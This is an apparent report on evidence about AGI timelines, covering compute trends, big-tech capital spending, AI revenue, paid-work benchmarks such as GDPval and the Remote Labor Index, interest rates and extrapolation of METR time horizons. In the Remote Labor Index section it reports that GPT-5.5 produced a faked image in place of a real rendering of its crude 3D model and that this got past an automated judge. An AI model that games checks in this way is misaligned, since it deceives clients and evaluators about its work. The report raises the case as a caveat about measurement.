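In July 2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest in Epoch AI's data, a year after the model's release. If the record had grown fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The gap is more likely due to secrecy than to a halt in growth, since Claude Mythos, for example, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors.

Estimates of the compute used to train closed models were already imprecise in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels "speculative", is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Anthropic had hinted that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but the top of Epoch's range for that model was still nine times the bottom. The closed models of 2026 have no comparable public estimates, so the best-known chart of training compute omits the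 most important systems.

Chip sales are easier to track. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023. Counting chips alone would understate the increase. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

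Training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year if the supply of new computing power grows only 2.5-fold, because the largest run would need double the share of new capacity each year. Developers have eased the problem by training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks growth in training compute could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips or spreading a run over several sites.

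Electricity is another constraint. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 100,000 chips in the example above would need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A run five times as large, with the same chips and duration, would need 350 megawatts, and another fivefold increase would bring it to 1.75 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. More efficient chips reduce these figures, but chip efficiency does not improve fivefold every year.

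### Why training compute has become a weaker signal

For several years, the model with the most training compute was usually the best one, but that stopped being a safe assumption in 2025. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but it was better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

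One reason is that developers shifted effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) takes GPT-5's design as some evidence that OpenAI saw better returns from reinforcement learning. The scaling law above applies only to text prediction in pre-training, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from reinforcement learning.

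Developers also increase the compute used to run a model by letting it reason for longer before it answers. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness varied widely with reasoning effort, although its training compute did not change.

A third use of compute is experiments. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Josh You as saying that companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training methods work best. The estimate for a final training run excludes this compute, even though it may explain why a smaller run produced a better model. Total research compute would be a better measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers.

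The jump in test scores with Claude Mythos suggests that the size of a training run still matters, so GPT-5 does not show that pre-training has stopped working. But a model can now improve greatly without a record-size run. Growth in computing power was already a weak indicator of approaching AGI, because it was likely whether AGI was near or far, and this makes it weaker still.

### Capital spending as an implicit forecast

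Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the whole year grew between January and October:

| Company | January plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
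| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies will spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027. If that estimate covers roughly the same companies as the 2026 figure, spending would rise by a little under 60%, compared with about 80% in 2026.

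Sarma and colleagues treat such spending as an implicit forecast by companies with their own money at stake. Some of these companies develop frontier models, so their executives may know things that other investors don't. Spending on this scale is new. The largest project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. These four companies now spend that much in less than six hours.

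A company that expects only strong demand for today's AI would build the same data centres as one that expects AGI. That demand exists. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year and that the company can't build data centres fast enough for its customers. Sarma and colleagues add that companies may invest for fear of being beaten by a rival, and that they have few other investments as attractive. The biggest spenders also make some of the boldest claims about AI, so their forecasts and their budgets are not independent evidence.

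Copying also means that the four companies' budgets are not fully independent evidence. If three of them just followed the first, all four budgets together would be no better evidence than the first company's alone.

Some companies investing heavily in AI show signs of financial strain. Business Standard reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet's free cash flow fell from $24.5 billion a year earlier to minus $9.1 billion, and it plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) finds that the advertising and retail businesses that fund the spending are slowing, in some cases because AI products are taking their customers. This makes a bubble plausible. If it burst, investors would have paid too much or too early, but AGI could still be close, just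 as the internet succeeded after the dot-com crash.

Capital spending is good evidence that more compute is coming but weak evidence that AGI is approaching. It would be stronger evidence if a company with access to unreleased models kept raising its budget while its rivals cut theirs, or signed contracts that would lose money unless AI became far more capable. Budgets can also change for reasons unrelated to AI's capabilities. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October because, Fitzgerald reports, outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

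### If growth in compute slows

*Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the leading models of 2031 will use only 11 times as much pre-training compute as those of 2028, or about 2.2 times as much each year. It also projects that the shortfall in training data will grow from fourfold to fifteenfold. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 6.6-fold a year instead of fifteenfold. The true figure might be lower, since researchers need compute for the experiments that improve algorithms. Forecasts that rely on compute would then give later dates.

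A slowdown in chip sales would take time to have its full effect. Suppose manufacturers sold 1, 2.5 and 6.25 units of computing power in three successive years, and then sales stopped growing. If no chips wore out, total capacity would still rise by 64% in the fourth year, from 9.75 units to 16. Developers could also move more of that capacity into research, or get better results from smaller training runs, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

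The implications of a slowdown for AGI would depend on its cause. If money or electricity ran short, developers would take longer to obtain the compute AGI requires, but observers would learn little about how much that is. If developers had the money and chips but stopped building larger models because recent ones had disappointed, that would be strong evidence against the view that scaling current methods is enough.

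## Revenue, work and financial markets

Spending on data centres depends on what companies expect AI to earn, while revenue, productivity and employment depend on what customers get from it. A laboratory can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar puzzles. Developers can't easily game revenue, productivity or employment in this way, because millions of customers stop paying when a product doesn't help them.

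These signals may come late, though, as they did with electricity. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) calls adoption rates and effects on GDP lagging indicators.

AGI could also exist for a while without affecting the wider economy. Laboratories already have finished models they haven't released, and one that built AGI might keep it in-house for safety testing or to speed up its own research. During that time the system would have no customers and would replace nobody outside the company. Normal job figures are therefore weak evidence that AGI is far away.

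### Two tests built from paid work

Some researchers avoid the delay by giving models paid work and judging the results. OpenAI did this with GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI did it with the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The two tests give very different impressions of how much work AI can do.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
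| Tasks | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals | 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past work |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, graphic design, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation, who don't know which version is AI's | Three trained evaluators, who decide by majority |
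| Standard | Which version is better, with ties allowed | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as equal to the freelancer's |
| First best result | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, 2025) |
| Later result | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 21.25% (Claude Opus 5.5, autumn 2026) |

OpenAI chose mainly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company writes a price quotation for a customer. Two equally good professionals would each win half of their comparisons, not counting ties, so a score of 50% is roughly human level. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. The judgements are noisy, since human experts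 agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

For the RLI, freelancers sold the researchers old projects, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. One project, which took a person 60 hours, asks for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Manus, a commercial AI agent, did acceptable work on only six of the 240 projects, worth $1,720 out of a total of almost $144,000. Agents sometimes failed in crude ways, such as delivering corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had wanted eight minutes.

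Brand and Burnham attribute the gap between the tests to the RLI's longer projects and the models' weakness at multimedia work. Later results support only the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that a model's success rate on the RLI doesn't fall as projects take people longer. A model may take minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours, but it still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. This is also a reason for caution about METR's time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder. That assumption holds for software but apparently not for freelance work in general.

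GDPval and RLI also apply different standards. A GDPval judge picks the better of two documents, and an attractive layout may sway the choice. An RLI evaluator decides whether a client would accept the work, so one serious defect can cause a project to fail.

RLI scores have risen quickly since the first tests, partly because the testers improved the setup. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. Agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. In this setup, GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%. The new setup can't explain the differences among these three models, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others had $50.

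On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 has since reached 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra 20.83%, a difference of one project. Astra fails nearly four-fifths of the freelance projects, despite scoring 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a favourable harness. The freelance projects are more relevant to the economic definition of AGI than those two benchmarks, but they cover only a small part of remote work because the RLI excludes jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team.

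A perfect score on either test would not amount to AGI. In both, the model gets a complete brief and has to produce one finished product, whereas employees often have to find out what the task is. When OpenAI removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, the models did worse. Brand and Burnham expect that if models saturated these tests, jobs would change much as programming has changed with coding agents, with people spending more time delegating and checking.

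The cost of human judging may also become a problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, for which it matched the human verdicts overall. For GPT-5.5, it gave a success rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the true figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge could notice this only by opening the crude 3D model that was supposed to have produced the picture. A future jump in scores on an automatically judged test of paid work could therefore be a false alarm.

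### Revenue and adoption

Customers already pay a great deal for AI. The most widely quoted figures are for annualised revenue, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. This estimates the current pace of revenue, not what a company has earned over a year. None of the figures below is audited.

| Company | When | Annualised revenue | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | The company |
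| OpenAI | 2025 | Over $20 billion | The company's chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and the August figure comes from The Business Times. The figure of nearly $70 billion comes from Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), and Anthropic's comes from Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

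The last two OpenAI figures are hard to reconcile. The reports appeared 47 days apart, and growth from $40 billion to $70 billion in that time would multiply revenue more than seventyfold if that rate continued for a year. More likely, the August figure was already out of date, or the two reports define revenue differently. Even with a wide margin for error, OpenAI's revenue has probably more than doubled since 2025.

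Adoption has grown much more slowly than revenue. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis shows that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, based on a Census Bureau question whose wording did not change. Some of the new revenue comes from consumers and from other countries, but the contrast suggests that existing business customers are also spending much more. This spending doesn't always raise profits. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as a year before.

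Revenue on this scale doesn't require anything close to AGI. Suppose 30 million professionals each cost their employers $100,000 a year, and an AI tool saves 5% of their time. The tool is worth up to $5,000 per person a year, or $150 billion in total, which is more than the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A technology that could never do more than 5% of these professionals' work could therefore support all of this revenue, and for a few years its sales could grow as fast as AGI's would.

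How customers pay for AI would be more informative than total revenue. If companies began to pay for it from their salary budgets, at a price per finished piece of work and with the supplier liable for mistakes, that would be much better evidence that AI could do whole jobs. Some timeline models nevertheless use total revenue as an input.

### Output per worker

Studies of what workers produce with AI give better evidence of how much it contributes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months. The officer measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

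The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured the change in each developer's output after adopting AI, relative to the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed. If adopters' output rose by 40% while the others' rose by 10% (invented figures), the estimated effect would be about 27%, because 1.4 divided by 1.1 is 1.27. They couldn't simply compare people who used AI with people who didn't, because early adopters had been far more productive to begin with.

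Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. With the strictest controls for changes over time, output is estimated to have risen to 1.5 times its earlier level rather than doubled.

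With more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not obviously suffer.

By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, but output per engineer had only doubled. If AI had done 90% of an engineer's whole job in negligible time, output could have risen tenfold under Amdahl's law. Most of the remaining work evidently involved tasks other than writing code. The company was an unusually favourable case because it set no limits on AI use and its management was enthusiastic, so He and colleagues regard their result as closer to an upper bound than an average. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose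 when to adopt AI.

Another weakness of the pull request count is that it was the company's official target, and people tend to produce more of whatever they know their employer is counting. Even economic data can therefore suffer from test-specific optimisation once a manager makes them a goal.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined whether the extra code written with AI led to more software releases and downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

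Releases may lag behind coding activity because testing, design and coordination hold them up, or because the additional code is less useful than the old code was. Downloads also depend on how many programs people want, which better programming can't increase very much. If bottlenecks explain the gap, releases should catch up as AI takes over testing and design too. A gap that persisted after that would suggest that much of the new code has little value. In either case, coding activity on its own greatly overstates the economic effect.

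### Young workers

If AI can do a job, employers may stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University looked for this effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, a large payroll company. They found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, but had not fallen similarly among older workers in the same occupations. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

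The 19% figure is a relative gap, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in the less exposed jobs and fell by 11% in the exposed ones, the gap would be about 19%, and much of it would come from the growth in the less exposed jobs.

The cause is also in dispute. Jobs that AI can do are usually done at a computer, as are jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn a lot from experienced colleagues nearby, so a company with a scattered workforce may prefer to hire people who already know the work. Remote work could therefore have reduced the hiring of young people in the same occupations that AI threatens. The pattern remained when the 2025 study left out occupations suited to remote work. That makes remote work less convincing as a full explanation, but it could still account for part of the gap, as could technology companies' surge in hiring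 during the pandemic and its later reversal.

If AI caused the whole gap, that would show that AI can replace some of beginners' work, such as writing simple code or answering routine questions. AGI would also threaten the jobs of people whose experience has protected them so far. A decline that spread to workers in their forties, in jobs with little connection to the technology industry, would therefore be much stronger evidence of approaching AGI than a wider gap among the young.

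### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computers and AI were about to make growth accelerate sharply. He also asked what economy-wide statistics would look like beforehand, and looked for those signs in the data.

His answer depends on how easily information can replace other things. Suppose the price of computing halves. If companies then buy three times as much, their spending on it rises by 50%, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper. If they buy only 1.5 times as much, their spending falls by 25%. Computing then becomes a minor input, and growth depends on whatever is still expensive. An economic singularity requires the first kind of response, among producers or consumers, over a long period.

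| What Nordhaus would examine | What it should do as a singularity approaches |
|---|---|
| Share of spending on information products | Rise, even though their prices fall |
| Productivity growth | Accelerate |
| Capital's share of national income | Rise towards 100% |
| Capital compared with output | Rise at an increasing rate |
| Computers and software as a share of all capital | Rise |
| Wages | Grow faster, although labour's share of income shrinks |

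In Nordhaus's model, wages rise because workers become more productive as capital grows, but the owners of capital gain even more. The prediction that wages rise might fail if AI could replace workers completely.

Most of the tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and the share of information technology in the capital stock were both rising, but slowly.

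His data come from before ChatGPT, and investment has changed a lot since then. The capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 is equivalent to more than 2% of US economic output, although some of the money goes abroad. This spending pushes up the share of computers in the capital stock, as the singularity requires. But companies invest before they know whether an investment will pay off, so a bubble can also produce a positive result on this test. Accelerating productivity across the whole economy would be stronger evidence. A doubling of pull requests at one enthusiastic company and a 30% rise in software releases don't come close to that.

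### What interest rates should do

Financial markets look ahead, so they might avoid the delay that affects the other economic signals. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. Their argument uses a standard rule from economics:

real rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth)

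Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike being poor in one period and rich in another. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest rates.

With impatience of 1%, aversion of 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the real rate rises by 8 percentage points to 11%. With aversion of 2, it would rise by 16 points.

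Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people who doubt they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save. High rates therefore couldn't show whether investors expected AI to go well or badly. Uncertainty about future income lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

Long-term real interest rates give a clear signal only if investors are fairly confident that rapid growth is coming. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs about $41 at a real rate of 3% and about $4 at 11%, the rate in the high-growth case. If investors gave that case a probability of only 10%, the bond would cost about $37.50 and yield about 3.3%. An observer could easily confuse a rise of 0.3 percentage points with the effects of government borrowing or central-bank policy.

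In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined how yields on US government bonds changed around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose bonds because share prices are ambiguous. A share can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they value future money differently, whereas the payment on a government bond is fixed.

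Yields fell, the opposite of what the simple rule predicts. The average decline exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. The decline was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the platform Metaculus moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. Yields often started to fall before a release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to the model. The results held in many checks, such as leaving out any three releases and controlling for other economic news.

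Taken literally, the rule implies that an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if impressive new models made investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi describe other ways good news about AI could lower yields. For example, the gains might go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income and want safe assets. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether falling yields mean lower expected growth. In related research by Kung and others, AI improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer, so investors accept a lower return.

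*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) casts doubt on the whole pattern. Björkegren examined 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases but rose by about as much around the open ones, and the combined effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why their releases would move expectations of AGI in opposite directions. He also found that the change in yields did not differ meaningfully depending on how Metaculus forecasts had moved. Andrews and Farboodi, however, got results similar to their original ones when they added releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which develop open models.

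The size of the effect is suspicious too. Using an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, Björkegren calculates that the 2023 and 2024 releases together would have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. That would be a remarkably large effect for at most 17 product announcements, the total in that version.

A more basic objection is that bond traders may simply ignore AGI. Most of them think about inflation, central banks and government debt, and many have to justify their results every quarter. A trader who expects AGI in ten years could bet on rising rates and lose money for nine years first. Being right may also bring little reward, because profits would be useless after a catastrophe and worth little in a world of abundance. The few investors who do expect AGI may therefore lack the money or the motive to move bond prices.

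Andrews and Farboodi's results count somewhat against this objection, because they suggest that bond prices respond to something about AI releases. But traders could respond to news about company profits or the demand for capital without having any view on AGI. If traders ignore AGI, ordinary interest rates are about equally likely whether it is near or far, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A large and lasting rise in long-term real rates would be more informative, particularly in several countries at once and if neither government borrowing nor the cost of building data centres could explain it.

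## Turning a trend into a date

Interest rates give at most a vague hint of when investors expect AGI. Forecasters who want a date usually extend a trend in capability until it reaches a level they think corresponds to AGI. METR's time horizon is a popular choice because it is measured in the time tasks take people, which gives forecasters an idea of where that level might be. For example, a system that can complete a year's work sounds like a substitute for an employee.

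### Four choices

The forecaster has to choose a starting value, a growth rate, the shape of the curve and the level that counts as AGI. If growth is steadily exponential, the calculation is:

months until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the best 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, roughly the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The table uses two doubling times: the 3.6 months reported in November 2026 and the seven months that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for the whole period since 2019.

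| Required horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.06 | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 5.64 | 20 months (May 2028) | 39 months (December 2029) |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.23 | 26 months (November 2028) | 51 months (December 2030) |

The dates are more than three and a half years apart, although every cell has the same starting value and the same type of curve.

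The growth rate depends mainly on how far back the forecaster looks. For the end of 2026, the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would have given about 60. Cotra forecast 24 hours, slightly above the long-run trend.

Requiring 80% reliability makes the dates later. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the starting value falls to eight hours and every row needs another 2.3 doublings. These add eight months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one, which moves the latest date in the table to April 2032. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the 50% and 80% trends have run nearly parallel, so this delay isn't shrinking as models improve.

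Errors in the starting value have a limited effect on the date, because doubling the value brings the date forward by only one doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error in those timings as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would move a date by four to eight months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would understate recent growth.

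Switching from test tasks to real work changes the date much more. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 50% horizon was roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubled every five months, so it would reach one working year in late 2030. The 80% horizon, at 16 minutes and doubling every 19 months, would reach one working year around 2047. That date deserves almost no weight, because it extrapolates a change between two months over 20 years. A shorter horizon might also be enough for real work, because a company can divide a year's project into smaller pieces. Still, anyone who uses the benchmark trend has to explain why the difference between test tasks and real work will not matter.

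### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an *automated coder*, AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder could fall well short of AGI, since most economically valuable work isn't programming.

The project's model simulates the growth of effective compute, including AI's contribution to research. It therefore needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would take. The August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimates this in three ways and combines the results.

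*Time horizons.* Each forecaster chooses the horizon an automated coder would need. Forecasters can allow for the gap between tests and real work by requiring a much longer horizon on METR's tidy tasks than the job would seem to need. The size of this allowance is a matter of judgement, and changing it moves the date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one, and that his median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The cut was one of four reasons for the move. It removes 1.6 doublings, which would take about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or roughly a third of the shift.

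The forecasters who use this method call its weaknesses "huge". They don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

*Coding uplift.* This is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20:

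5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Uplift is based on engineers' actual work, so it already accounts for the gap between tests and jobs, but it is hard to measure. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. He also thinks the current uplift could be as low as 1.04, based on a METR study. Starting from 1.04 would delay the automated coder by nearly two years, to 2030.

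The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it developed an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and the share of its computing power that a company uses to serve customers.

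The forecasters give most weight to uplift and then adjust the result for factors outside the model. Their forecasts in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

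These dates assume that developers go as fast as technology allows. Lifland adjusts his dates later because he expects that the model has unknown mistakes and that training data may run short. The medians differ by just over two years even though all three people use the same model and discuss the same evidence.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. New evidence on that estimate caused the next large revision.

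### The update of November 2026

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that even the most aggressive of the three August forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

All of the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define such a system as better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than this report's definition of AGI requires. Their methods gave these dates for a superhuman AI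 researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
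| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model, if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration | During 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors but think it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also call their attempt to explain why the August model was wrong "highly preliminary".

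The dependence on METR's estimate is a more serious weakness than the haste. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts, but METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it contributes a factor of about 1.2 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The low end would have been far less surprising in August.

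Discarding simulations that don't match an observation is a sound method if the observation is accurate and the model is right. But an observation that had less than a 4% chance is also a reason to doubt the observation or the model. The predicted dates are also sensitive to which observations the simulations must match. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because the remaining simulations had slower growth between May and November than most of those that matched November alone.

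thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. One reason for caution is that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can make large differences to the date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches an even earlier date than the AI Futures Project, superintelligence within a year, but presents it as the "naive extrapolation" if the acceleration compounds.

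### Faster or slower than exponential

The shape of the curve depends on whether acceleration compounds. The table compares a steady exponential with two invented alternatives, again starting from a 40-hour horizon and a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
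| One working year | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Three working years | 19 months | 26 months | 36 months |

The first curve reaches an infinite horizon after 36 months, because the doubling times add up to a finite total (3.6 / 0.1).

The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, called their time horizon, may grow faster than exponentially. Somebody who can manage a two-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a four-year one, so later doublings may be easier than earlier ones. A system that could do everything people can do would also succeed at least as often as they do on tasks of any length, so it would have no finite horizon. Steady exponential growth never reaches that point. If such a system is possible, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point, though this doesn't show when.

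The flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's shorter tasks provides some indirect support. Going from month-long to year-long tasks could turn out to be easy in the same way, or it could be unusually hard, since it may require learning on the job.

The other argument for faster growth is that AI speeds up the research that produces the next doubling. In the AI Futures Project's model, progress looks exponential for some time and becomes faster than exponential only as the automated coder gets close. A steady exponential trend so far is therefore no evidence against this view.

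People who expect a slowdown usually cite limits on compute. Part of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, which developers could expand very quickly while it used little of their computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, it will use all of that compute after two years and can then grow only as fast as the total. Even with such a slowdown, *METR Time Horizons* gives a median estimate of three years to AGI.

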